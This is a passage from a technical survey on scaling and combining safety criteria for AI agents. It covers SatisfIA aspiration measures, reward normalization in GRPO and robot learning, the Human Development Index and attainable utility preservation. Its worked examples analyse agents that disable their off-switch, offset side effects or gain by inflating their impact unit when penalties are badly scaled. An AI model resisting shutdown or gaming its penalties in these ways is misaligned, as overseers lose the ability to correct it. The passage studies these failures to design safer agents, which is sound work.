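- **Squared extremity of Delta:** SED = 4 · [(δ(a) − δ_min) / (δ_max − δ_min) − ½]²

SDA is low when an action leaves the aspiration nearly where it was, which helps keep the variance of the Total low. SEA is 0 when the aspiration lies in the middle of what is feasible after the action, and 1 when it is at either end. SED does the same for the action's immediate effect, compared with the effects of the other actions.

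SDA divides by the range feasible from the state, and SED by the range over available actions. SEA divides by the range feasible after the action being rated, so its normalizer can differ between actions. In the shopping problem from the first section, the aspiration was 2.5 apples. Taking public transport leaves 2 to 4 apples feasible, so the aspiration lies a quarter of the way up and SEA is 0.25. Walking leaves 3 to 6 feasible. The closest feasible value to 2.5 is 3, at the bottom of that range, so SEA is 1. Staying at home leaves only 0, so the formula divides zero by zero. The designer has to add a rule for this case, and depending on the rule, staying at home could count as perfectly moderate or as extreme as possible.

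SatisfIA tests these criteria on an agent that must come home with 14 apples after a week. Each day it can harvest up to six apples or eat up to six, so it has 13 actions, from −6 to 6. Minimizing either SEA or SED alone leads to the extreme actions that both criteria were supposed to prevent. If the agent minimizes only SEA, it harvests the maximum on the first two days and then has almost nothing left to do. If it minimizes only SED, it does nothing for four days and has to harvest the maximum on the last two.

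The project then adds SEA and SED and reports that the agent still harvests six apples on the first day. Its calculation compares (14 − 6)² + (6 − 0)² = 100 for six apples with (14 − 5)² + (5 − 0)² = 106 for five. These are the raw squares, without their normalizers. On the first day the feasible Totals after action a reach 36 apples to either side of a, while the actions reach six apples to either side of zero. The definitions therefore give

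SEA + SED = ((14 − a)/36)² + (a/6)²

This is 1.05 for harvesting six apples, 0.158 for harvesting one and 0.151 for harvesting none. With the normalizers kept, the agent harvests nothing on the first day.

Continuing the calculation through the week gives the following harvests. On the last day, each action leaves only one feasible Total, so SEA is undefined and the last row uses SED alone.

| What the agent minimizes | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
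|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SED | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| SEA + SED without normalizers | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | one more apple on day 5, 6 or 7 | | |
| SEA + SED with normalizers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 or 5 | 5 or 4 |

The properly normalized sum never makes the agent harvest the maximum, so the example is weaker evidence against adding normalized criteria than SatisfIA's account suggests. The agent still puts off most of the work instead of harvesting an even two apples a day. This supports the project's broader diagnosis that criteria covering only the next step don't account for what the agent will have to do later.

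On the first day, leaving out the normalizers has the same effect as giving SEA 36 times the weight of SED. The agent goes from harvesting nothing to harvesting the maximum, and the cause would be easy to miss because both formulas look like equal-weight sums of two squares.

### An exchange rate that drifts during the episode

SEA divides a squared distance in apples by (6d)², where d is the number of days left after the present one, while SED always divides by 6². A squared apple therefore counts 1/d² as much in SEA as in SED, a ratio of 1/36 on the first day and 1 on the sixth. This scaling makes SEA nearly irrelevant at the start of the week, which is partly why the agent puts off its work.

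SDA drifts in the same way, because it divides by the square of the width of the range of feasible Totals. That range runs from −42 to 42 apples on the first day, a width of 84, but is only 12 wide on the last day, so the same deviation counts 49 times as much then. With a target of 14, no action on the first day causes a deviation, because 14 apples remain feasible whatever the agent does. If the target were 40, doing nothing on the first day would leave at most 36 apples feasible. That deviation of 4 would give an SDA of 16/84² = 0.002, while the same deviation on the last day would give 16/12² = 0.11.

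This kind of drift does harm because different quantities shrink at different speeds, which changes the exchange rates between criteria. The number of apples in stock shows what the agent did each day, so with T days left there are 13^T possible sequences of states, and their entropy is at most T ln 13 nats. This bound falls only sevenfold over the week. If the designer normalizes entropy by this bound, adds SDA and gives both a weight of 1, the agent's exchange rate is as follows.

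| Days left | Width of feasible Totals (apples) | Entropy bound (nats) | Squared apples accepted to avoid one nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 84 | 17.95 | 393 |
| 4 | 48 | 10.26 | 225 |
| 1 | 12 | 2.56 | 56 |

Such an agent can make trades that leave it worse off. On the first day it would accept 100 squared apples to avoid one nat, and on the last day it would accept one nat to avoid 60 squared apples. If the amounts add up over the week, the two trades together add 40 squared apples and leave the entropy unchanged.

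SDA is meant to keep the variance of the Total low. If the agent tosses a coin between two actions whose aspirations lie 4 apples above and below the present one, the toss adds 16 apples² to that variance, whichever day of the week it happens. So for SDA, the drift can't be defended by arguing that late deviations are more serious because there is less time to correct them.

A simple fix is to compute the ranges at the start of the episode and keep them throughout. SDA would then divide by 84² every day. The exchange rate would still depend on the length of the task, since a two-week version would start with a width of 168 and every deviation would count a quarter as much.

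### Automatic temperature

Once the agent has a combined loss L(a), it still needs a value for β in the softmin rule. SatisfIA suggests a formula for designers who don't know what value to use:

β = η / (max L − min L)

The maximum and minimum are over the available actions. The most likely action is then always e^η times as likely as the least likely one, so η = ln 50 ≈ 3.91 gives odds of 50 to 1. This applies range normalization to the combined loss instead of to each criterion, and it has the same weakness.

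Suppose only two actions are available, with losses of 0.01 and 0.02. Automatic temperature makes the better one 50 times as likely as the other. Adding a third action with a loss of 1.01 makes the range 100 times as large, so β falls to a hundredth of its value and the better of the original two becomes only 1.04 times as likely as the other. The agent was far too decisive before the third action was added if the gap of 0.01 is trivial, and is far too indifferent afterwards if the gap matters.

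The running example shows the effects of both kinds of normalization. Without D, the sums of A, B and C are within 0.2 of each other, and automatic temperature with η = ln 50 raises C's probability from 37% to 86%. With D added, normalizing the criteria puts A ahead, and automatic temperature makes the agent less decisive because D's sum is so high. A's probability is then 54%, and C's drops to 18%.

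For safety, a worse problem is that automatic temperature guarantees every action a minimum probability. The worst action is always one-fiftieth as likely as the best, whether it is slightly worse or catastrophic. If only one action is that bad, the agent picks it at most about 2% of the time. But if the agent has one good action and a hundred equally terrible ones, it picks a terrible one two-thirds of the time. With a fixed β, a sufficiently bad action has a probability close to zero. The designer could avoid the problem by removing bad actions before the draw, or could at least set a minimum for β. But either remedy requires the designer to judge which losses are large, and automatic temperature was meant to make that unnecessary.

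### Fixed bounds and what they cost

Bounds that depend on neither the state nor the available actions prevent both reversals and drift. If the designer divides entropy by the same number of nats in every decision, D cannot change how A compares with C, and a nat is worth as much on the last day as on the first. Martin and Mazzotta compared global and local scaling, along with two other ways of adding up criteria, on a hypothetical decision about ecosystem services, and caution that the results may depend on the method.

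Bounds that hold everywhere tend to be very loose. Suppose an episode in the running example has 100 steps, each with a million possible next states. The entropy of the future is then at most 100 · ln 1,000,000 ≈ 1,382 nats. If the Total always lies between 0 and 100 euros, its variance is at most 2,500 squared euros, which happens when half the probability is at each end. If a single auxiliary reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, attainable utility can change by at most 100 points. With these bounds, the three sums are 0.0060 for A, 0.0063 for B and 0.0051 for C. C still has the lowest sum, but at β = 1 the softmin rule gives each action a probability of about 33.3%, so the criteria have almost no effect.

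The designer can restore their influence by raising β, but that doesn't help when one bound is much looser than the others. Suppose a closer analysis shows that this agent could never cause more than 20 nats of entropy. The bound of 1,382 is still valid, but with the tighter one the sums become 0.105 for A, 0.056 for B and 0.153 for C, so B wins. The tighter bound makes each nat count 69 times as much, although it gives no new information about how bad a nat is. Proving a tighter bound would therefore change the agent's priorities, probably unintentionally.

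Some criteria have no finite bound. For example, divergence from a default policy grows without limit as the default probability of an action approaches zero. The designer must pick a cutoff and decide how to score values above it. If every score above the cutoff counts as 1, the agent can't distinguish a bad action from a much worse one when both exceed the cutoff, which is where the criterion matters most.

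### The value of a year of life in the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) shows what fixed endpoints can imply. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses it to compare countries by life expectancy, education and income, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. UNDP's *Human Development Report 1994* (1994) introduced fixed endpoints, including 25 and 85 years for life expectancy. The *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the current endpoints as 20 and 85 years for life expectancy and $100 and $75,000 for yearly income per person, which is converted to a logarithm before rescaling. The index is the geometric mean of the three rescaled values (the cube root of their product).

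These choices put a price on a year of life. For a country with life expectancy L and income Y below $75,000, the extra income that makes up for the loss of a small part of a year, expressed per year, is

Y · ln(Y/100) / (L − 20)

The upper endpoints cancel out, but the lower ones remain. UNDP's worked example is Benin, with a life expectancy of 60.8 years and an income of $3,806. A year of life there is worth about $340 under the formula, or 9% of income. With the 1994 lower endpoint of 25 years, it would be worth $387. In the nine countries whose income exceeded $75,000 in 2023, extra income doesn't count, so no increase in it could make up for a loss of life expectancy.

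The economist Martin Ravallion calculated these prices in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), after UNDP switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean in 2010. He found that a year of life was worth $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, and about $9,000 in the richest. Zimbabwe could have raised its score by gaining $0.52 per person while losing a year of life expectancy. Ghislandi, Sanderson and Scherbov (2018) found in *A Simple Measure of Human Development* that a year was worth about 10% of income everywhere under the older arithmetic mean.

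Ravallion attributes most of the fall to the geometric mean, but adds that other endpoints would have made the index less sensitive to the change. The English School's *New HDI 2010* gives the lower endpoint for income in 2010 as $163, the lowest value observed since 1980. When a country's income is near that endpoint, the logarithm in the formula is close to zero, and so is the value of a year of life in the index. For a country with an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47 years, that value is $0.50 if the endpoint is $163 and $3.69 if it is $100.

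Francisco Rodríguez (2010), then UNDP's head of research on human development, rejected this reading in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, not welfare, so its trade-offs do not represent the value of anything and show only that extra income adds little to people's capabilities in rich countries. Ravallion (2010) replied in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* that the trade-offs are simply ratios of the index's weights, and that UNDP had itself changed the formula because it disliked the old trade-offs. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Ravallion's preferred alternative gives more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible rankings of countries.

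Rodríguez's defense is somewhat persuasive for an index that people read alongside other information. It would not help the designer of an agent that chooses actions by a combined score, because the agent acts on the score's trade-offs whether or not anyone regards them as values.

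## Scaling by statistics gathered during training

An agent can compute a criterion's exact range only if it has a model of the task that is small enough to search. An agent that learns by trial and error usually has only a record of its past episodes, so it has to estimate a normalizer from the scores in that record.

Kanazawa and Gupta (2023), in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give three formulas for doing this. In each round of training, their algorithm runs a batch of episodes, adds up each kind of reward over an episode to get a return G, and rescales the returns in one of these ways:

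- (G − mean) / standard deviation
- (G − median) / interquartile range
- (G − median) / (maximum − minimum)

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values. As with range normalization, only the divisor affects the trade-off. The formulas work equally well for safety criteria, where lower scores are better.

An agent can also carry statistics over from one batch to the next. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) tracks the lowest and highest returns seen so far in training and divides by the difference between them.

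An older method, *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022), sets the scale from experts' behavior. It learns a reward function from each expert's demonstrations, along with a policy that imitates that expert, and divides the reward function by the absolute value of that policy's average return. The agent then learns weights for the reward functions from people's choices between pairs of episodes. Without the scaling, a single choice between episodes with very large rewards could rule out many of the possible weights.

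| Normalizer | Data it comes from | What a normalized difference of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | the latest batch, or a running average over recent episodes | a typical deviation from the agent's average result |
| Interquartile range | the latest batch | the width of the middle half of the agent's results |
| Running minimum and maximum | every episode so far | the gap between the worst and best results so far |
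| Expert's return | episodes run by a policy that imitates the expert | as much as the imitator earns in a whole episode |

The expert's return stays fixed during later training, but it depends on where the reward function's zero lies. Suppose an imitator earns 10 points in an episode of 50 steps. Dividing by that return makes a difference of 5 points count as 0.5. Adding one point to the reward at every step does not change which behavior is best, but it raises the imitator's return to 60, so the same difference counts as only 0.08. Most safety criteria avoid this problem because they have a natural zero, but a careful expert scores close to zero on them. The more careful the expert, the smaller the divisor and the more the criterion counts.

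### When one reward dominates the sum

The main argument for scaling each criterion by its own statistics is that otherwise the criterion that varies most dominates the combined score. The clearest experiments on this come from language models trained by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. Training reinforces each answer according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Designers who use several rewards have usually added them and then scaled the sum.

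*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when uncorrelated rewards are added together, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is σ_i/σ, where σ_i is that reward's standard deviation and σ is the standard deviation of the sum. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has very little effect on training. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding makes both correlations 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

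They tested this on translation into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Before training, 14.7% of outputs from one model, Llama, were not in Chinese. After training on the plain sum of the two rewards, the figure was 68.7%, because the model could raise its readability score by writing in another language. With each reward scaled separately, it was 5.6%. Removing the division by the standard deviation did not help (70.7%), since the readability reward still varied more than the accuracy reward.

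Their simplest test is weaker evidence for separate scaling in general. An agent chose among 50 actions and received three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. Separate scaling found good actions faster than GRPO did. But the same action had the highest expected value for all three rewards, so the agent faced no trade-off, and the reward with the highest variance was mostly noise. A large standard deviation can mean that a criterion is hard to measure or that the actions differ greatly on it. Dividing by it reduces the criterion's influence in both cases, which may be a mistake in the second.

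*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found another problem with scaling the sum. Suppose a model writes two answers, each scored pass or fail on two tests. If the first answer fails both tests and the second passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second passes both, the advantages are the same. Scaling each reward separately before adding gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second answer passes both tests, so passing both counts for more than passing one.

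They compared the methods on a task in which a model learns to call software tools. One reward, between −3 and 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and another, either 0 or 1, measured whether the output had the right format. Separate scaling scored higher than GRPO on both rewards. When they changed GRPO only by removing the standard deviation, the model did as well on correctness but failed to learn the format, perhaps because the correctness reward has a range six times as wide. On a set of competition mathematics problems, separate scaling improved accuracy by up to 6.3% over GRPO.

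*Two is better than one* (2026) reports a similar imbalance between two rewards. One rewards agreement with the model's other answers and lies between 0 and 1. The other rewards the model's confidence, and its scale depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. When the two were added before scaling, the confidence reward influenced the training updates about ten times as much as the agreement reward, and accuracy fell.

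These results show that an accidental difference in scale can ruin training and that separate scaling removes the difference, but not that every objective should have equal influence. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when objectives differ in priority, such as safety and style. Adding weights after scaling may not be enough. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often concentrates on the easier one whatever the weights are.

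### A normalizer that moves with the policy

The statistics describe the agent's own behavior, so they change as it learns. In the running example, suppose the agent divides each criterion by its standard deviation over recent episodes and adds the results with equal weights. Early in training, the standard deviations are 1 nat, 10 squared euros and 0.2 points of auxiliary reward. As the agent learns to keep its earnings steadier, the second falls to 2 squared euros.

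| Standard deviation of the variance scores | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 squared euros | 3.90 | 2.90 | 3.85 | B |
| 2 squared euros | 5.50 | 6.50 | 6.25 | A |

The exchange rate has dropped from 10 squared euros per nat to 2, and the agent now prefers A to B, although neither action has changed and nobody has revised the weights. The direction of the change is also odd, because each remaining unit of a hazard counts more as the agent controls that hazard more consistently, while a hazard the agent handles erratically counts for little.

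How quickly the preference changes depends on the settings of the running average. *K-Score* (2026) points out that running averages depend on decay rates and window sizes, which becomes a problem when the policy, and with it the distribution of rewards, keeps changing. Suppose the true standard deviation in the example suddenly falls from 10 to 2, and the agent tracks the squared deviation with a running average. If each new episode has a weight of 1%, the agent switches from B to A after about 260 episodes. With a weight of 0.1%, the switch takes about 2,600 episodes.

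With moving normalizers, the policy and the statistics depend on each other, so they settle together. They may be able to settle at more than one combination, in which case two training runs with the same weights could end with different exchange rates between criteria. Moving normalizers could therefore be a problem even if only the final trade-off matters.

The obvious remedy is to estimate the statistics once and keep them fixed. Ichihara and colleagues tried this on translation into Japanese. They measured the mean and variance of each reward on texts from 2021 and used those values throughout training. The model did only slightly worse than with statistics recomputed for each group of answers, and it did not sacrifice accuracy for readability. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing it for each group. However, they warn that other translation data have different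 statistics, and that this mismatch can make learning unstable.

### Noise that counts as much as a hazard

If a criterion hardly varies, its standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies the remaining variation. Suppose all available actions have the same disordering potential, but the agent's estimates of it are off by about 0.01 nats, while the actions' effects on attainable utility really differ by about 0.1 points. After each criterion is divided by its own standard deviation, both vary by about 1, so an error of 0.01 nats affects the choice as much as a real difference of 0.1 points. With β = 1 and equal weights, an action whose disordering potential is overestimated by one standard deviation is only 37% as likely as it should be relative to the others.

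*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum for the noise in GRPO, measured as the variance of the estimated training update. Other things being equal, this minimum is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for a prompt. If the rewards have a tenth of the usual standard deviation, the minimum is a hundred times as high.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives an example of the loss of information. Three answers with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 differ much more in quality than three with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, yet subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. In a diagnostic experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model improved faster and reached higher rewards when trained without the division.

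This result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that dropping the standard deviation did not help, because the two experiments concern different comparisons. Liu and colleagues used two rewards whose scales differed arbitrarily because of how they had been defined. In the other experiment, the same reward varied more on some prompts than on others, and that difference was informative. A designer can remove the arbitrary difference and keep the informative one by computing one standard deviation per criterion over many situations, rather than a new one in each situation.

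Most implementations also add a constant to the divisor, often so small that it only prevents division by zero. A larger constant would suppress noise. With 0.5 nats added, an error of 0.01 nats becomes 0.02 after scaling instead of 1. But the constant has the criterion's unit, so choosing it means judging how many nats are too few to matter.

### Rare catastrophes

Suppose 99 episodes have damage scores spread evenly between 0 and 10, and in one more episode the agent crashes and scores 1,000. The crash affects the three kinds of normalizer very differently.

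| Normalizer | Its value without the crash | Its value with the crash | An ordinary difference of 5, scaled with the crash included | The crash's scaled distance from the mean or median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.9 | 99 | 0.05 | 9.9 |
| Maximum − minimum | 10 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| Interquartile range | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | about 200 |

Scaling by the standard deviation or the full range lets one crash set the scale, which nearly erases the differences among ordinary episodes. Both methods also limit the crash's own score. Among 100 episodes, no value can lie more than √99 ≈ 9.95 standard deviations from the mean, so a crash a thousand times worse would get practically the same score.

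The crash is an outlier, so it doesn't affect a scale set by the interquartile range. Kanazawa and Gupta found this method the most useful of their three because the scale stays stable when a fatal failure, such as a robot falling over, brings a large penalty. Robots fall often while they are learning, and a scale that changed with every fall would hide the differences between good and mediocre ways of walking.

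This is a reason for caution if falls are the main concern. A crash that is ignored when setting the scale can still affect what the agent learns, since its scaled score is about 200 in the example, but the effect depends on how the algorithm uses that score. The simpler of Kanazawa and Gupta's two algorithms sets all negative scores to zero before updating the policy, which they found makes training more stable. Neither a fall nor a slightly disappointing run then affects the update, so the agent learns to imitate its good episodes but does not learn that falling is worse than walking slowly.

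Robust statistics also fail on criteria that measure rare hazards, where they might seem most useful. If a hazard occurs in fewer than a quarter of episodes and the criterion is otherwise zero, both quartiles are zero, and so is the interquartile range. The agent would then have to divide by zero, or by a small constant that the programmer added to the denominator.

A large penalty can work well if the failure is common enough to appear in the data. When Ichihara and colleagues added a heavy penalty for output in the wrong language to the readability score, the share of non-Chinese output fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with separate scaling. Separate scaling shrank the penalty along with the rest of the readability score, but the failure still scored far worse than anything else on readability. The untrained model made this mistake in about one output in seven, so there were many examples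 to train on. A catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per episode has a 90% chance of not occurring in 1,000 episodes. If it doesn't occur, no statistic from those episodes can reflect it, so the designer has to estimate its size from another source, such as accident records.

### Scaling in recent robot learning

In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) avoid scaling each reward term separately because doing so would erase the trade-offs that designers in robot learning usually write into the rewards. In one of their tasks, for example, the penalty on motor torque has a coefficient of 0.0000025. Dividing this penalty by its standard deviation would cancel the coefficient, so a coefficient of 1 would have the same effect.

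They instead center each component's advantage and divide all of them by the same number, the standard deviation of their sum. The combined signal then always has a variance of 1, and the ratios between components stay the same. In terms of the softmin rule, this changes β but not the ratios of the weights. It therefore doesn't make nats and squared euros comparable, so the designer has to do that beforehand.

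Munn and colleagues tested their algorithm on 13 simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs each. It did better than the standard algorithm on 10 of them, and the average improvement was 4.6%. However, the algorithm also changes what happens when two components pull the policy in opposite directions, and none of the variants they compared scales the components separately. The results show that training can work well with the ratios intact, but they don't show how much the scaling contributed.

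Murillo-González and colleagues combine their running minimum and maximum with a smoothed worst-case objective, which depends mostly on the reward furthest from its ideal value. They trained a wheeled robot to search an area for objects while limiting its exposure and exploring thoroughly. They measured performance by hypervolume, which is larger when an agent does well on all objectives together. Averaged over eight sets of weights, their method scored 0.291, compared with 0.200 for the best alternative and 0.199 for a weighted sum. The weighted sum also used dynamic normalization, so scaling alone cannot explain the gap. Their method also adjusts conflicting updates, and it scored 0.187 without that step.

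A running range can only widen, which is a weakness under a worst-case rule. Suppose the returns for avoiding exposure have so far ranged from −10 to 0. A return of −10 then has a normalized value of 0, so the rule prioritizes this objective. If the robot has one disastrous run at −100, a return of −10 has a normalized value of 0.9 from then on. The rule would then prioritize other objectives, even though the run had just shown that the returns for avoiding exposure can be far worse than −10.

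Another approach adapts the range to what the user wants. In *MODULI*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a model on recorded robot runs, each labeled with the relative importance of objectives such as speed and energy saving. A user states these preferences and asks the model for a normalized return of 1 on every objective. If the range comes from the whole dataset, this request is usually impossible, because the fastest run is not the one that saves the most energy. Yuan and colleagues therefore take the minimum and maximum only from runs with similar preferences. This raised the hypervolume from 2.70 million to 5.20 million for expert recordings of a two-legged walking robot, and from 4.02 million to 5.03 million for lower-quality recordings.

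Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the same normalization in a larger model. They train it first on a broad set of runs from six simulated robot environments and then on the best of those runs. It achieved a higher hypervolume than Yuan and colleagues' model in 11 of 12 tests with expert recordings that had some of the preferences removed. Both models scale returns in the same way, so this result is not further evidence for the normalization itself.

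Scaling within neighborhoods suits this purpose because the normalized return is a request to the model rather than a term in a sum. It would be a misleading measure of safety, because a perfect score for disruption would mean only that a run caused as little disruption as the best recorded run with similar priorities. If everyone who made recordings with those priorities was careless, a careless run could get a perfect score.

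## Scaling against inaction in attainable utility preservation

A criterion that compares an action with a baseline can also be scaled by what the agent could still achieve from that baseline. To measure a change in attainable utility, an agent already has to estimate how much of each auxiliary reward it could collect after the no-op. In attainable utility preservation, Turner and colleagues divide the change by that amount. An action that destroys a tenth of what the agent could otherwise achieve then scores 0.1, whether the auxiliary rewards are large or small.

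### The penalty and its two denominators

Unlike the aspiration-based agents of the first section, this agent maximizes a reward. It subtracts a scaled penalty from the primary reward R, which it earns for its task:

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · PENALTY(s,a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY is the sum, defined in the first section, of absolute changes in attainable utility. The designer can define SCALE as either the penalty of some mild action or the total attainable utility under the no-op, Σ_i Q_i(s,∅). The second option requires positive auxiliary rewards.

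In the running example, actions A, B and C change attainable utility by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05 points. If the agent could still collect 2 points after the no-op, the second version gives scores of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.025. If the designer instead picks a mild action that changes attainable utility by 0.05 points, the scores are 6, 4 and 1. The ranking is the same, but the scores are forty times as large, so λ must be a fortieth as large to keep the same trade-off.

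The scaled penalty has no unit, so λ is an amount of primary reward. Under the second version, λ is how much of that reward the agent will give up to avoid a change as large as everything it could achieve after the no-op. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how badly the primary reward might be misspecified.

The mild-action version comes from an "impact unit" that Turner proposed in 2018. The designers build a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip when it receives a signal. At every step, the agent estimates how much sending the signal would change its attainable utilities, and that change is the unit. The designers set a budget of N units. All utilities lie between 0 and 1, so an action whose impact exceeds the whole budget is never worth taking.

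Suppose the agent expects a 95% chance that somebody will shut it down. If it waits, it can achieve 0.05 in expectation on each goal, and if it disables the off-switch, it can achieve 1, a change of 0.95. With an impact unit of 0.5 and a budget of one unit, the scaled penalty is 1.9, so the agent leaves the switch alone. With a budget of three units, the penalty is only 0.63, so the agent disables the switch, which scores 0.37 compared with 0.05 for waiting. The paperclip makes the unit easy to picture, but the designer still has to judge how many units of impact are safe.

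An agent also benefits from a larger denominator, the impact unit, because it lowers the penalty on every other action. Turner therefore added a prohibitive penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to increase the unit. He also suggested setting the unit to the smallest nonzero impact among 50 similar actions, in case one of them was unusually disruptive. But a unit that is too small could stop the agent from doing anything useful, if every useful action slightly raised the chance of a shutdown and the paperclip signal did not.

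### Choosing a baseline

The no-op affects the score twice, because both PENALTY and the second version of SCALE depend on it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. In one of the worlds, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for departures from the starting state takes the plate off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

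The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. An agent with this baseline leaves the sushi alone, but it misbehaves in a world where it earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt. Without the agent, the vase would have fallen and broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

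Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. With this baseline, the agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue afterward.

However, comparing single steps misses delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step the agent is on, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now gives an attainable utility of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Waiting one step gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1 instead of 250, and dividing by the no-op value reduces it to 0.004.

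Turner and colleagues solve this by simulating both branches for several more steps, so that the agent compares acting and then waiting with waiting the whole time. In the second branch the agent ends up switched off, so the penalty for acting is large. The designer must then choose carefully where to measure SCALE, because attainable utility in that branch is zero.

Krakovna and colleagues also point out that if an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. The agent therefore isn't penalized for side effects that the crash would also have caused, such as spilling coffee in the car, but staying on the road counts as a huge change. Suppose the agent can attain 200 points of auxiliary reward if it steers and 2 if it crashes. The penalty for steering is 198, or 99 after dividing by the no-op value. With λ = 0.67, the agent would lose 66 points of primary reward for staying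 on the road. A baseline such as "follow the road" would avoid this problem, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares:

- **Options:** the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck for good.
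- **Damage:** a person walks back and forth across the agent's path.
- **Correction:** the episode ends early unless the agent disables an off-switch.
- **Offset:** the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and should not put it back.
- **Interference:** a pallet is moving toward a person, and the agent should not stop it.

An episode lasted at most 20 steps, and completing the task earned 1 point. The researchers subtracted 2 points for the side effect when they scored performance, but the agent did not observe this penalty. They used 30 random auxiliary reward functions and set λ to 0.67. SCALE was the total attainable utility under the no-op. The agent learned its auxiliary Q-values over 6,000 episodes, acting at random in the first 4,000.

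They then changed one design choice at a time. A check mark means the best possible outcome.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| No simulation of later steps | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Starting-state baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Inaction baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Penalty for decreases only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
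| Relative reachability | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| No penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

The results support the stepwise baseline, the simulation of later steps and the use of absolute changes. An agent penalized only for decreases in attainable utility disables its off-switch. Random auxiliary functions worked surprisingly well, and five of them were enough.

The table includes no version of the method without SCALE, so it gives no evidence that dividing by SCALE helps. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability penalty has no such denominator and fails two of the five tests, but Turner and colleagues attribute those failures to its baseline and to its counting only decreases. They expect it to pass all five with their own choices for both.

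### Why λ above 1 stops the agent

In the four worlds with a goal square, reaching it ends the episode. The agent can then collect no more auxiliary reward, so every Q_i after that action is zero. PENALTY becomes the sum of the no-op values, which is exactly SCALE, and the ratio is 1. Reaching the goal therefore earns

1 − λ

The agent gains 0.33 by finishing when λ = 0.67, but it never finishes when λ is above 1 because the penalty then exceeds the reward.

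The best argument for dividing by SCALE is that it keeps the threshold at 1 whichever random functions the designer draws. Without SCALE, 30 auxiliary functions with an average no-op value of 200 would give a threshold of 1/6,000, or about 0.00017, and the threshold would change with every new set of functions.

However, the calculation treats finishing a task as a total loss of attainable utility, the same as the agent's destruction. It does so because of how the episodes end, which has little to do with disruption. Treating completion this way also means that no value of λ works well for the agent that doesn't simulate later steps. In Correction, that agent leaves the off-switch alone only if λ is above 1, but with λ that high it would never reach the goal in the other worlds.

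### Which changes of unit cancel

Turner and colleagues prove two statements about rescaling. The first concerns a designer who replaces every auxiliary reward function R_i by cR_i + b, with the same positive c and the same b for all of them. Each attainable utility then becomes

Q_i′ = c·Q_i + b/(1 − γ)

The second term is the discounted sum of the constant b over all future steps. It cancels in the difference, so PENALTY is multiplied by c. If SCALE is the penalty of a mild action, it is also multiplied by c, and the agent's reward doesn't change.

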